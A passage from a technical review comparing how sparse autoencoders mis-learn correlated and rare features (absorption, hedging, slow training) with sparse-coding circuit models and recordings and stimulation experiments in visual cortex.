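Absorption requires the child to have a latent of its own. When the dictionary is too small to provide one, the parent's atom can change instead. Suppose the parent latent outputs 1 whenever the parent is present, and let d be its atom. The average squared error on those inputs is

0.8‖f₁ − d‖² + 0.2‖f₁ + f₂ − d‖².

The error is lowest at the average of the two inputs, d = f₁ + 0.2f₂, where it is 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the correct atom f₁. The averaged atom matches neither input exactly, since it adds a little of the child when the child is absent and too little when it is present. Its total error is still lower because squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones.

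If the coefficient can vary with the input, the best direction changes slightly, to f₁ + 0.24f₂. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (*Feature Hedging*, 2025) trained a one-latent SAE on features with these frequencies, and its latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent.

Hedging needs only a correlation, not a hierarchy. Let the second feature be present with probability p when the latent fires and q when it doesn't. An SAE's decoder also has a constant bias, which can supply the average qf₂ on every input. The best atom is then

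d = f₁ + (p − q)f₂.

When the features are independent, the atom has no f₂ component, although the bias includes some of f₂. When they occur together less often than chance, the atom has a negative f₂ component. Chanin and colleagues found the same signs in all these cases in their toy SAEs.

A sparsity penalty does little to reduce hedging in a hierarchy, because the latent fires on the same inputs whether its atom is pure or mixed. The penalty can help when the second feature also appears alone, because including that feature in the encoder may make the latent fire more often. Inhibition cannot help, because the missing feature has no unit of its own to compete with the others.

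| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Does the child have a latent? | Yes | No |
| What the change reduces | Sparsity cost | Reconstruction error |
| Relationship between the features | Hierarchy, or frequent co-occurrence | Any correlation |
| Effect on the parent latent | Silent on some inputs that contain its feature | Atom tilted towards or away from another feature |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

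Changing the dictionary's width therefore replaces one error with the other. Adding a latent for the child can remove the child's component from the parent's atom, but it also makes absorption possible.

### Rare features learn slowly

A feature may also lack an atom because the dictionary has not trained for long enough. An atom receives a gradient only from inputs on which its latent is active. For an isolated feature present with probability ρ, the error in its atom therefore shrinks as e^(−ηρt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. A feature present on one input in ten thousand takes a thousand times as long to learn as one present on one input in ten.

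Vafaii and colleagues extend this to a whole dictionary of on-off latents, with the codes held fixed. Let Φ* be the best dictionary for those codes, and let E be the average of aaᵀ. The diagonal of E contains the frequency of each latent, and the other entries show how often each pair is active together. Gradient descent follows

dΦ/dt = −η(Φ − Φ*)E.

The slowest combination of atoms takes at least ρ_max/ρ_min times as long to learn as the fastest. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i. If the frequencies of K latents follow the more general form ρᵢ = c i^(−α), the slowest combination takes at least K^α times as long as the fastest.

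The equation also shows that a dictionary is slower to distinguish features that often occur together. Suppose two features are each present on 10% of inputs and occur together on 9% of inputs. The dictionary learns what they have in common at a rate proportional to 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19, but it learns the difference between them at a rate proportional to 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01. Telling them apart therefore takes as long as learning an isolated feature present on 1% of inputs.

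Many SAEs are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Near the best dictionary, this size is proportional to √ρ, so dividing by it makes the learning rate proportional to √ρ instead of ρ. Vafaii and colleagues prove that the spread of rates is still at least K^(α/2).

The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's predicted distribution of data. For this decoder, it multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the matrix E expected under the prior. If the expected E matches the actual E, the inverse cancels the actual E and every atom approaches its target at the same rate.

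| Slowest learning time relative to the fastest (α = 1) | 16,384 latents | 524,288 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | At least 16,384 | At least 524,288 |
| Adam | At least 128 | At least 724 |
| Natural gradient, matched prior | 1 | 1 |

These results describe a simplified stage of training in which the codes are fixed. The Adam result also fixes the optimiser's scaling at its expected value for the best dictionary. In real training, a latent that never fires on a rare feature receives no gradient from it, and rescaling a gradient of zero leaves it at zero. The amount of data also limits what a dictionary can learn, since a feature present on one token in a million would appear about 50 times in the 50 million tokens that Vafaii and colleagues used to train their Gemma-2-2B dictionaries.

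The natural gradient changes how quickly the atoms reach Φ*, but Φ* itself stays the same. If the dictionary has fewer atoms than there are features, some features must go without. In the simplest case of isolated features, an atom for a feature of strength s reduces the average energy by

½ρ(s − λ)²

when s exceeds λ, and by nothing otherwise. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 on one input in a thousand saves 0.00018. A feature of strength 0.5 on one input in twenty saves 0.00025, only slightly more, although it is fifty times as common. Rarity reduces the benefit of an atom in proportion, while weakness reduces it faster and can eliminate it.

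### Anti-Hebbian inhibition

The gradient for one atom depends on the full reconstruction, which depends on the activity and weights of every other unit. A synapse in the brain probably has access only to the activity of the two neurons it connects, so models of cortical learning use local rules.

Peter Földiák proposed an influential set of such rules in 1990. *Unsupervised learning by a nonlinear network* (2018) describes his network, in which the units receive feedforward connections from the senses and each unit inhibits all the others. The feedforward connections are Hebbian, meaning that they strengthen when the neurons at both ends are active together. The inhibitory connections, called anti-Hebbian, also strengthen when two units are active together, which makes those units less likely to be active together again. Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020) list many later networks that combine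 lateral inhibition with Hebbian learning.

One of these is SAILnet, a network of spiking neurons that Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons*, trained on patches of natural images. Its 1,536 units developed the main types of receptive field found in the primary visual cortex of macaques. If nᵢ is the number of spikes unit i fires in response to an image x, the changes after that image are

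Δwᵢⱼ = α(nᵢnⱼ − p²) for the inhibition between two units,

Δθᵢ = γ(nᵢ − p) for a unit's threshold,

Δqᵢ = βnᵢ(x − nᵢqᵢ) for its feedforward weights.

Here α, β and γ are learning rates, and p is a target of 0.05 spikes per image. A unit's threshold rises when it fires too often and falls when it fires too seldom, which is called homeostasis. Inhibition between two units grows when they fire together more often than independent units would.

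Zylberberg and colleagues derive these rules approximately from a constrained optimisation, in which the network minimises reconstruction error while keeping every unit at the target rate and every pair of units uncorrelated. SAILnet therefore removes correlations between units, whereas sparse coding assumes in its penalty that units are independent.

In the LCA, inhibition between two units equals the overlap between their features, so perpendicular features never inhibit each other, whereas in SAILnet inhibition depends on how often the units are active together. The two largely agreed on natural images, because units with similar receptive fields received similar input and so came to inhibit each other strongly. They would differ for perpendicular features that constantly appear together, such as legal vocabulary and numbered clauses. Suppose two such features are each present on 5% of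 inputs, always together, and each unit has a target rate p of 5% and fires at most once per input. SAILnet's rules allow both units to fire on only p² = 0.25% of inputs, which is one in twenty of those containing the features. For both units to reach their target rate, at least one would have to fire on inputs without its feature.

The feedforward rule has a similar difficulty. If a unit spikes at most once per input, the rule on average stops changing the unit's weights when they equal the mean of the inputs on which it fires. If the parent and child units fired exactly when their features were present, the parent's weights would become f₁ + 0.2f₂ and the child's f₁ + f₂. These are the same mixtures as in hedging and absorption, even though both features have units and the rule has no sparsity penalty. The true gradient avoids them by subtracting what the other units reconstruct. The feedforward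 rule omits this term, which Zylberberg and colleagues show is small when activity is sparse and uncorrelated. Their approximation therefore relies on inhibition to remove the correlations first.

Lin and Tang (2018) object in *Dictionary Learning by Dynamical Neural Networks* that Hebbian and anti-Hebbian learning of this kind does not correspond to a rigorous learning objective. They add feedback connections that carry the reconstruction back to the input neurons. Comparing the network's activity with feedback off and on then gives each neuron enough information to approximate the true gradient.

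### A uniform target rate works against rare features

SAILnet's threshold rule gives every unit the same target firing rate, but natural features vary widely in how often they occur. We can infer the effect on rare features from the rules, although Zylberberg and colleagues did not test it.

Suppose a feature appears in one image in a thousand, and a unit fires once each time. The unit's average rate is then 0.001, far below the target of 0.05, so its threshold falls until it fires on 5% of images. Even if it still detects every occurrence of its feature, only 0.001/0.05 = 2% of its spikes come from that feature. Its feedforward weights move towards the mean of all the images it fires on, so the other 98% of spikes gradually pull the weights away from the rare feature.

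One unit cannot cover a feature that is more common than the target rate. If a feature is present on 25% of images, a unit can respond to only a fifth of its occurrences, so the network would need about five units. A uniform rate therefore favors splitting common features among several units and combining rare ones with other things.

Two aspects of SAILnet weaken this effect. First, a unit can in principle fire up to 50 spikes per image, so it could meet the target by responding strongly to one image in a thousand and to nothing else, but not if its feature were rarer than that. Second, units do not match the target exactly. When Zylberberg and colleagues stopped training and measured the units on 50,000 patches, the average rates varied widely. They attribute this to the size of the learning steps, which keep moving each threshold above and below its ideal value. A unit may therefore stay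 below the target for a while, but the rule keeps pushing its rate back toward it.

SAE training sometimes includes a milder form of homeostasis to keep latents from going permanently silent. Vafaii and colleagues tested BatchTopK with a rule called MinFire, which reserves a place for each latent's strongest positive activation in every batch of 1,024 inputs. Latents with a positive input in every batch therefore fire on at least about one input in a thousand, but the rule sets no common target rate. By the same argument, if a latent's feature were present on one input in a million, nearly all of the latent's activity under this rule would come from other inputs. They turned the rule off for the last tenth of training.

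The iterative model BeFOND gives each latent its own prior probability of being active and moves that prior towards the latent's observed rate. A rare latent can therefore remain rare.

### Learning the dependencies

BeFOND's prior treats latents as independent and gives each its own probability, but this does not remove the incentive for absorption. The parent-child example shows why, counting only the bits needed to record which latents are active and ignoring their strengths. With the true atoms, the latents are active with probabilities 0.25 and 0.05, and coding them independently takes 1.10 bits per input. With the merged atom, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.05, and coding them takes 1.01 bits. Merging makes the latents more nearly independent, so it saves bits even under a well-fitted independent prior.

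A prior that knew the real joint frequencies would need 0.99 bits with either dictionary, and this part of the objective would no longer favour merging. Garrigues and Olshausen built a model that can learn such dependencies. Each atom has an on-off variable sᵢ, equal to 1 or −1, and the prior over all of them is

p(s) ∝ exp(½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢsᵢ).

A positive Wᵢⱼ makes two atoms more likely to be active together, and a negative one makes this less likely. The term bᵢ controls how often each atom is active on its own. In a model with 256 atoms trained on natural images, the strongest couplings were mostly positive and linked atoms with similar orientations. SAILnet would respond to the same joint activity with inhibition, because it is designed to remove correlations rather than use them as evidence.

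At a similar reconstruction quality, the model used about half as many active atoms as ordinary sparse coding. For a group of ten strongly coupled atoms, its predicted activity patterns diverged from the observed ones by 0.02, compared with 0.1 for a baseline that treats atoms as independent. But the model was no better at removing noise or filling in missing parts of images, perhaps because its sparser codes were less robust to noise.

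The experiment doesn't establish whether learned dependencies prevent absorption. Garrigues and Olshausen first trained the dictionary with an independent prior, then refined it using the learned couplings. The atoms changed little in the second stage, so any merging the independent prior had caused could have remained.

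## Recordings from visual cortex: weak stimuli and crowded scenes

In the two-feature circuit with a soft threshold, a strong feature made a weak one easier to detect when their directions were similar and harder when they were opposed. In recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1), by contrast, a strong stimulus usually suppresses the response to a weak one, even when the two have little in common.

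### Two gratings at once

Busse, Wade and Carandini (2009), in *Representation of Concurrent Stimuli by Population Activity in Visual Cortex*, implanted 10 × 10 grids of electrodes in V1 of anaesthetised cats. Each grid covered 16 square millimetres, enough to sample neurons with a wide range of preferred orientations. The stimuli were gratings, patterns of parallel light and dark stripes. A grating's contrast is the difference in brightness between the two. A single grating produced a peak of activity at the sites that preferred its orientation, and raising the contrast made the peak taller without widening it.

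The researchers then superimposed two gratings of different orientations and fitted the population's response as a weighted sum of its responses to each grating alone:

R₁₊₂ = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂.

A grating with a weight of 1 contributes as much as it does alone, and one with a weight of 0 contributes nothing. One experiment with perpendicular gratings gave these weights:

| Contrast of first and second grating | Weight of first | Weight of second |
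|---|---|---|
| 12% and 6% | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 12% and 12% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 12% and 50% | 0.02 | 0.92 |

The first grating is the same in every row. Alone, it drove a large response, but beside a 50% grating, the population's activity barely reflected it. Its effect depended on its strength relative to the other grating.

The pattern held across nine experiments, in which the gratings differed by 30, 45 or 90 degrees. A model that weighted both gratings equally had a fit quality of 94% when their contrasts were similar and 82% when they were not. A model that ignored the weaker grating fit worse when the contrasts were similar (73%) and better when they were not (92%). For gratings of equal contrast, the average weight was 0.67. An earlier study of tree shrews had found 0.5, which is plain averaging, and Busse and colleagues suggest that the species or the type of signal recorded may explain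 the difference.

### Division and subtraction

A single formula covers the whole range of contrasts:

R₁₊₂ = r_max (c₁ⁿG₁ + c₂ⁿG₂) / (c₅₀ⁿ + c_rmsⁿ), with c_rms = √(c₁² + c₂²).

Here c₁ and c₂ are the contrasts of the two gratings, G₁ and G₂ are the peaks of activity they produce, and r_max is the largest possible response. A single grating of contrast c₅₀ produces half that response. This model is a form of divisive normalization, in which the total contrast of the stimulus scales down every neuron's response. The model had five parameters and fitted the data almost as well as the weighted sum, which had 21.

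The median parameters were n = 1.5 and c₅₀ = 13.1%. With these values, a 12% grating alone produces 47% of the maximum response. Beside a 50% grating, it contributes 10% of the maximum and the stronger grating contributes 85%, which correspond to weights of 0.21 and 0.96. The exponent accounts for part of this imbalance, because it turns a contrast ratio of 4.2 into a response ratio of 8.5. For two 12% gratings, the formula gives weights of 0.76 each, close to the measured 0.77. In the unequal pair, the weaker grating's measured weight of 0.02 is much lower than the predicted 0.21.

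Inhibition in the LCA is subtractive, and units with perpendicular atoms do not inhibit each other. The normalization formula instead divides responses by a term that depends only on contrast, so a strong grating suppresses a weak one at any angle. Division also preserves the ratios between neurons' responses and never reduces a response to exactly zero, as subtraction can. TopK resembles division in that a strong latent can displace a weak one whether or not they overlap.

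The effect also occurs in awake people, so anaesthesia doesn't explain it. Busse and colleagues recorded from them with 128 scalp electrodes and estimated which currents came from V1. They flickered the two gratings at different rates so they could separate the responses. Adding the second grating reduced the response to the first, and the fitted parameters were almost the same as for comparable signals in cats.

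Later stages of vision might not recover the weak grating. Busse and colleagues simulated a neuron in MT, an area that processes motion. The neuron combined V1 responses to signal the direction in which a whole plaid moves. When the plaid's two gratings had contrasts of 75% and 25%, the neuron mostly followed the stronger one. Without normalization in V1, this bias was much smaller.

### Stimuli outside the receptive field

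A neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual scene in which a stimulus can drive it. Stimuli in the area around the field, called the surround, do not drive the neuron on their own, but they can change its response to a stimulus inside the field. Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002) varied the contrast of gratings in both regions and concluded that signals from the surround divide the neuron's response. Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001) arrived at a similar rule from the statistics of natural images. They divided the output of each image filter by a weighted sum of its neighbours' outputs and chose the weights that best suited those statistics. The filters then behaved much like typical V1 neurons.

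Natural scenes stimulate both regions at once. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded from 61 neurons in two awake macaques. They showed short films that imitated what a neuron would receive as the animal's gaze moved over a photograph, using image patches between one and four times as wide as the receptive field. For a neuron with response rᵢ to frame i of an n-frame film, they measured sparseness as

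S = [1 − (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n).

S is 0% for a neuron that responds equally to every frame and 100% for one that responds to a single frame. Its average rose from 41% for the smallest patches to 52%, 61% and 62% for the larger ones. In a subset of 36 neurons, the surround significantly changed the response to 29% of frames, and suppressive effects outnumbered excitatory ones by about 4.5 to 1.

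This statistic describes how selective one neuron is over time. Sparse coding requires that few neurons be active at any one moment, and Zhu and Rozell caution that selectivity over time does not establish this. Vinje and Gallant did find that responses pooled over all neurons also became sparser, and that pairs of neurons responded less alike. But they recorded the two neurons in each pair in separate sessions, so the data cannot show one neuron suppressing another. Random sequences of gratings produced about the same sparseness as natural films, so the effect may not depend on natural structure.

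### How well sparse coding predicts suppression

Zhu and Rozell tested whether an LCA would show the same effects without being modified to produce them. They trained a dictionary on natural scenes, selected 72 units, and repeated published experiments on them with one set of parameters. Lengthening a bar beyond a unit's receptive field reduced its response, as in many real neurons. Once the bar outgrew the field, the unit's direct input levelled off. Inhibition kept growing, mostly from units that lay along the same line and matched the long bar better. The LCA also reproduced suppression by large gratings and by a second, perpendicular grating. The second effect is possible because each grating activates many atoms, and some of these overlap with atoms activated by the other grating.

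The sizes of the effects match less well.

| Measurement | Recorded neurons | LCA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of response to a low-contrast grating that remains after adding a perpendicular one | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Same, for a high-contrast grating | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Preferred stimulus size at low contrast, relative to high contrast | 2.3 | 1.16 |

In both columns, the response to the weak grating falls by a larger fraction than the response to the strong one. But the recorded neurons kept only about a tenth of their response to the weak grating, while the LCA units kept more than half. Zhu and Rozell suggest that the gap may arise because real neurons' responses level off at high contrast and the LCA's do not. The normalization formula includes this leveling off. Competition over overlapping atoms therefore explains only part of the drop in cortical responses to weak stimuli.

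The match also depended on stopping the circuit early. Zhu and Rozell ran it for 25 small time steps per stimulus. When they let it settle fully, an unrealistically large share of units fell silent. A dictionary with an exact solver could therefore suppress more than the cortex does.

Distance sets another limit. Capparelli, Pawelzik and Ernst (2019), in *Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects*, point out that the LCA's units interact only when their input fields overlap, whereas most surround experiments use stimuli that extend far beyond the neuron's field. They added connections between separate image patches u and v:

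bᵤ = aᵤ + C aᵥ and bᵥ = aᵥ + Cᵀaᵤ.

The b values reconstruct the two patches, the sparsity penalty applies only to the a values, and C records which features in one patch tend to accompany which features in the other. If an edge of strength 1 continues across both patches and the relevant entry of C is 0.5, then, ignoring shrinkage, each a value is 0.67, because 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 1. Each edge alone would need an a value close to 1. Context has therefore suppressed the a units by a third, but the b units still represent both edges at full strength. An experimenter who recorded only from the a units would miss that the network as a whole had preserved the signal.

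### Crowding

People often struggle to identify an object among close neighbours even though they can see that it is there, an effect known as crowding. In *Spatial contextual effects in primary visual cortex limit feature representation under crowding*, Henry and Kohn (2020) measured how much information V1 loses under crowding. They recorded from populations of tens of neurons in anaesthetised macaques while showing a small target grating, either alone or surrounded by eight others. They then trained linear classifiers to distinguish between two target orientations using the neurons' responses, with a separate classifier for each type of display so that it could adjust to any predictable suppression.

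The discrimination threshold was the difference in orientation at which the classifier was right 75% of the time. In one population, it rose from 8.2 to 10.9 degrees when the distractors were present. The average increase over 18 populations was only 8%, but it was nearly 50% in the populations that carried the most information about the target. Thresholds rose by 68% in people who viewed the same display and by 59% in awake monkeys who viewed a similar one. When the classifier was trained on isolated targets and tested on crowded displays, the average increase was 21%. Part of the increase can therefore come from using a classifier that doesn't account for the suppression.

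On average, the distractors reduced the neurons' responses to 78% of their former size. Henry and Kohn explain the loss of information with a simple noise model. If a neuron fires f(θ) spikes on average for orientation θ, and its spike count has a variance equal to that average, its information about small changes in θ is

I = f′(θ)² / f(θ).

Dividing every response by d divides the numerator by d² and the denominator by d, so the information falls to I/d. A neuron suppressed to half its response loses half its information, and because thresholds vary as 1/√I, the threshold for a population of such neurons rises by 41%. Subtracting a constant leaves the slope f′ unchanged and reduces the noise, so it loses no information as long as the response stays above zero. In some neurons in the experiment, distractors raised the response by a constant, which added noise without adding signal.

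This argument does not apply directly to an SAE, because its latents have no spiking noise. Halving a latent's value loses no information unless a threshold or ranking then sets the latent to zero.

### Suppression as correct inference

A smaller response can also be appropriate when a texture continues from the surround into the receptive field, because the neuron's input is then largely predictable and a full response would repeat what its neighbours already signal. This reason for suppression does not apply when the surround belongs to a different object. *Cortical Surround Interactions and Perceptual Salience via Natural Scene Statistics* (Coen-Cagli, Dayan and Schwartz, 2012) turns this idea into a model that generalises divisive normalization, in which the surround influences a neuron to the degree that the surround and the receptive field are statistically dependent.

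Later recordings from macaque V1 agree with this account. Suppression was stronger for photographs in which the centre and surround appeared to belong together. Scrambling the structure of the surround while leaving the centre unchanged greatly weakened the suppression. Henry and Kohn point out that crowding similarly eases when viewers can separate the distractors from the target. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Gestalt modulation of surround suppression in macaque V1* that Michael Herzog's laboratory observed this when the target and the flanking lines differed in length.

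Context can even strengthen responses. *Cortical long-range interactions embed statistical knowledge of natural sensory input* describes imaging cat V1 while showing parts of natural films through two adjacent openings. Activity was higher when both parts appeared together, especially when they came from the same film. *Sparse Deep Predictive Coding captures contour integration capabilities* (Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues, 2019) reports a related result in a two-layer sparse coding network, where feedback from the second layer increased the number of active units in the first and favoured edges that formed continuous contours.

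These findings make it plausible that much surround suppression removes redundancy, but they do little to justify the suppression of the weak grating in the cat experiment. A horizontal grating does not predict a perpendicular one, so a code that omits the second loses information about the stimulus. Busse and colleagues also cite behavioural experiments in which a superimposed grating made a test grating harder for people to detect. The case of crowding is less certain, because Henry and Kohn's classifiers show a loss only in the neurons they recorded, and a larger population might preserve more of the information.

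An LCA cannot limit suppression to redundant features, because the overlap between two atoms is the same whether or not their features belong together in the current input.

### Alternating between stimuli

A neuron could also preserve information about both stimuli by responding to one on half the presentations and to the other on the rest. Each response would clearly signal one stimulus, but the average over many presentations would look like a compromise between the two. Caruso, Mohl and colleagues reported such switching in an auditory area of the midbrain and in a visual area that responds to faces (*Single neurons may encode simultaneous stimuli by switching between activity patterns*, 2018).

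Jun, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinated multiplexing of information about separate objects in visual cortex*, looked for switching in macaque V1. They counted each unit's spikes over 200 milliseconds and compared several explanations of its responses to two gratings. Among the cases where one explanation was clearly the best, that explanation was switching in 33% when the gratings lay side by side, but in only 2% when they were superimposed. Neurons that switched and preferred the same grating tended to switch together, with a median correlation of 0.49, compared with −0.14 for those with different preferences. The population thus leaned towards one grating on each presentation, but some neurons usually still responded to the other.

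So alternation may preserve responses to separate objects, but it is unlikely to preserve the response to the weak grating in the cat experiment, where the two gratings were superimposed. The weights also suggest this. If the whole population had switched between its two single-grating responses, each weight would equal the share of presentations that produced that grating's response, and the two weights would add up to 1. For two 12% gratings, they add up to 1.54. For the 12% grating paired with the 50% one, a weight of 0.02 would mean that the population responded to the weak grating on about one presentation in fifty.

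A standard SAE cannot alternate this way because it always produces the same code for the same activation. A feature that loses on one activation will therefore lose every time that activation recurs.

### Which circuit causes the suppression

A neuron that fires less when a second stimulus appears may be receiving inhibition from its neighbours or less excitation. Busse and colleagues describe the circuit behind normalization as "far from clear". The possible contributors they list are synaptic inhibition, changes in input noise and nonlinear responses in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye. They also found suppression in the local field potential, which mostly reflects activity below the threshold for spiking, so the spike threshold in V1 probably contributes only a little.

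Some suppression begins before the cortex. *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices* (Sachdev, Krause and Mazer, 2012) explains that light in the surround of a retinal cell can cancel the effect of light in its centre, and that cells in the thalamus have the same arrangement. V1 could inherit part of its suppression from the retina and thalamus.

A successful model also does not identify the circuit. Zhu and Rozell note that separate inhibitory cells could carry the LCA's inhibition, that the competition could work by division instead of subtraction, and that nonlinear input from the thalamus might achieve similar results without any recurrent network. Distinguishing these possibilities requires experiments that change the activity of chosen cells and measure how other cells respond.

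## Stimulation experiments in visual cortex

In an LCA with a soft threshold, forcing one unit's output up by δ changes the output of an active neighbour by −gδ, where g is the overlap between their atoms. Sparse coding therefore predicts that neurons with similar preferences suppress one another and that neurons with perpendicular atoms do not directly affect each other. The anatomy of mouse V1 suggests the opposite, because excitatory neurons with similar preferences connect to one another more often and more strongly than other pairs.

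Indirect effects complicate the prediction. Suppose unit 2's atom overlaps those of units 1 and 3 by 0.6 each, the atoms of units 1 and 3 are perpendicular, and units 2 and 3 are active. Raising unit 1's activity by δ lowers unit 2's by 0.94δ. Unit 3 then receives less inhibition and rises by 0.56δ, even though its atom doesn't overlap unit 1's. An experimenter who stimulates one neuron and records from another measures the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

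### One neuron at a time

Chettih and Harvey (2019), in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, made this measurement in awake mice. They gave excitatory neurons in layer 2/3 of V1 one protein that makes a cell fire when a laser strikes it and another that glows when the cell is active. Two-photon stimulation focuses the laser tightly enough to target one cell. In nine cells recorded electrically under anaesthesia, each stimulation added about six spikes over a quarter of a second. Stimulation combined with a faint grating activated a target cell slightly less than the grating it responded to most did alone, so the added activity was within the normal range.

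Stray light could mimic a real effect by driving a neighbour directly. To guard against this, the researchers put the light-sensitive protein in only 20 to 60 neurons per field of view and excluded every pair less than 25 µm apart. They stimulated 518 target neurons and also aimed the laser at 295 control sites that had no light-sensitive cell. During each stimulation the mouse saw a drifting grating at 10% contrast. For 153,689 pairs of a target and another neuron, they calculated

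influence = (response with stimulation − mean response on control trials) / standard deviation,

using control trials with the same grating and averaging over repeats. The standard deviation is that of the difference across trials.

On average, stimulating a neuron suppressed the others. Neurons within about 70 µm of the target tended to become more active, suppression peaked at about 110 µm, and the two effects balanced beyond 300 µm. Chettih and Harvey used regression to separate the effects of distance, signal correlation (how similarly two neurons respond to different stimuli) and noise correlation (how similarly their activity fluctuates around those responses). Pairs with a higher signal correlation suppressed each other more at every distance examined. Suppression also increased with similarity in preferred orientation and in preferred temporal frequency, but not with similarity in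 preferred spatial frequency, although the neurons were clearly tuned to it.

Noise correlation had the opposite effect among nearby neurons, making the influence more positive. The pairs whose activity was most alike from moment to moment excited each other. These pairs were too rare to change the average much, but they show that suppression does not always grow with similarity.

When the grating matched the stimulated neuron's preferred orientation, stimulation reduced the other neurons' response to that orientation by about 2% but did not significantly change their overall activity. A decoder that read the orientation from these other neurons became about 2% less accurate. The population as a whole may not have lost information, because the decoder left out the stimulated neuron, which was signalling the same orientation more strongly. In an LCA, a unit with extra output also reduces its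 neighbours' activity, because it already accounts for part of the input.

The result fits both the LCA and SAILnet, because neurons with similar tuning usually overlap and are often active together. Distinguishing the two theories would require pairs of neurons that are often active together despite having dissimilar receptive fields.

### Small effects in noisy data

A typical influence was 0.021, or 2.1% of the other neuron's variation from trial to trial. Averaging n repeats leaves a standard error of 1/√n, which is 0.076 for 175 repeats, about the number that each pair received. The noise in each pair's measurement was therefore more than three times as large as the effect. Together, the two give a spread of

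√(0.076² + 0.021²) = 0.079,

only about 4% more than noise alone. Chettih and Harvey found a difference of this size between the targets and the control sites. They estimate that a single pair would need about 2,500 repeats for the effect to equal the noise.

We therefore cannot tell from these data which particular neurons compete. The conclusions rest on averages from experiments with more than 10,000 pairs each. Removing the pairs with the largest influences did not change the overall pattern, which suggests that it comes from many weak effects rather than a few strong ones. A typical influence was 5.4% of average activity, but increases and decreases largely cancelled, leaving a net drop of about 0.5%. This is a substantial effect for a few spikes in one cell among thousands.

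### From one neuron to a hundred

Natural stimuli activate many similar neurons at once. In *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025), Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues stimulated more than 1,000 groups of neurons in 15 mice. Each group contained 1 to 100 pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, all with the same preferred orientation. The mice saw only a grey screen, so any orientation signal in the surrounding cells had to come from the stimulation.

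Ogando and colleagues trained a decoder on responses to real gratings of four orientations, then applied it to the activity that stimulation evoked in cells outside the stimulated zone. At chance, the decoded orientation would differ from the stimulated group's preferred orientation by 45 degrees on average. When one or two cells were active, it shifted away from their preferred orientation. With 10 to 100 cells, it shifted towards it. They call the shift away "suppression" and the shift towards "completion", the latter because the surrounding network extends the pattern that the stimulation began.

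Completion came with a drop in the average activity of nearby pyramidal cells, for stimulated groups of every size. Large groups most strongly suppressed the cells that preferred the perpendicular orientation, which left the matching cells relatively more active. Small groups affected the average activity of matching and perpendicular cells about equally, and their effect appeared only in the weighted pattern of activity that the decoder used.

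A purely linear network cannot reproduce this reversal, because the effect of ten cells is the sum of their separate effects. If each cell reduces the evidence for an orientation, ten together reduce it more. The LCA has the same limitation while its set of active units stays fixed. If n units each overlap a neighbour by g and each gains δ, their direct effect on it is −ngδ, which is negative for every n. Ogando and colleagues reproduced the reversal in a model by making excitation grow more slowly than inhibition at first as the number of active cells increased. As a result, inhibition dominated with one or two active cells, and excitation dominated with 25.

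The effect of stimulation also depends on the position of the cells. Oldenburg, Hendricks and colleagues (2024), in *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, stimulated 160 groups of ten cells in 13 mice, again while the mice viewed a grey screen. Cells more than 30 µm from any stimulated cell were suppressed on average, while closer cells with tuning similar to the stimulated cells became more active. When the stimulated cells were similarly tuned to each other, close cells with different tuning were suppressed if the group was compact and activated if it was scattered.

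Oldenburg and colleagues also delivered about 100 pulses in total to groups of 3, 10 or 33 cells. Average suppression did not differ significantly between group sizes, but it increased with the total number of pulses. Group size may therefore have little effect on how much activity the network loses overall, but a strong effect on which orientation the remaining activity favours.

### The inhibitory cells that carry the competition

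Pyramidal cells excite their targets, so they can suppress one another only through inhibitory cells. Ogando and colleagues compared two types of inhibitory cells, named after the proteins they contain. Parvalbumin cells became less active when pyramidal cells fired, whatever their preferred orientation. Somatostatin cells became more active as more pyramidal cells were stimulated, and those that shared the stimulated cells' preferred orientation responded most strongly.

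The researchers then stimulated groups of about ten somatostatin cells. Pyramidal cells with the same preferred orientation lost more activity than those that preferred the perpendicular orientation. Together, the two experiments show a loop in which a pyramidal cell excites similar somatostatin cells, which inhibit similar pyramidal cells. Like-suppresses-like competition needs this connection, which exists alongside direct excitation between similar pyramidal cells. Large groups also drove somatostatin cells strongly, so completion occurs when excitation outweighs this inhibition.

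Another experiment tested whether the inhibition helps distinguish stimuli. Stimulating somatostatin cells that preferred an orientation within 45 degrees of a visible grating reduced the decoder's average error by about 27%. Stimulating cells with less similar preferences did not significantly improve decoding. Stimulating the matching cells reduced the evidence for orientations 45 degrees to either side of the grating but preserved the evidence for the correct one. Ogando and colleagues interpret this as explaining away, in which the true orientation accounts for activity that might otherwise count as evidence for neighbouring orientations.

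Chettih and Harvey used a simple network model to show why inhibition between similarly tuned neurons would be useful. They gave the model a mixture of gratings at 60 and 120 degrees. Neurons that preferred 90 degrees also received strong input, because the inputs from the two gratings overlapped. With inhibition between similarly tuned neurons, the network suppressed this false signal and recovered a response close to the sum of the responses to the separate gratings. With the same total inhibition spread evenly, its output was little more than a thresholded copy of its input.

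### How wiring sets the sign

Sadeh and Clopath (2020), in *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, calculated when excitation between similar neurons turns into suppression. Their simplest network has two excitatory populations and one inhibitory population. Let J be the strength of the excitatory connections and αJ the strength of the connections from excitatory to inhibitory cells. If each inhibitory connection has strength 2J, the total influence of one excitatory population on the other is

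ψ = [J + 2J²(1 − α)] / [1 + 4J²(α − 1)].

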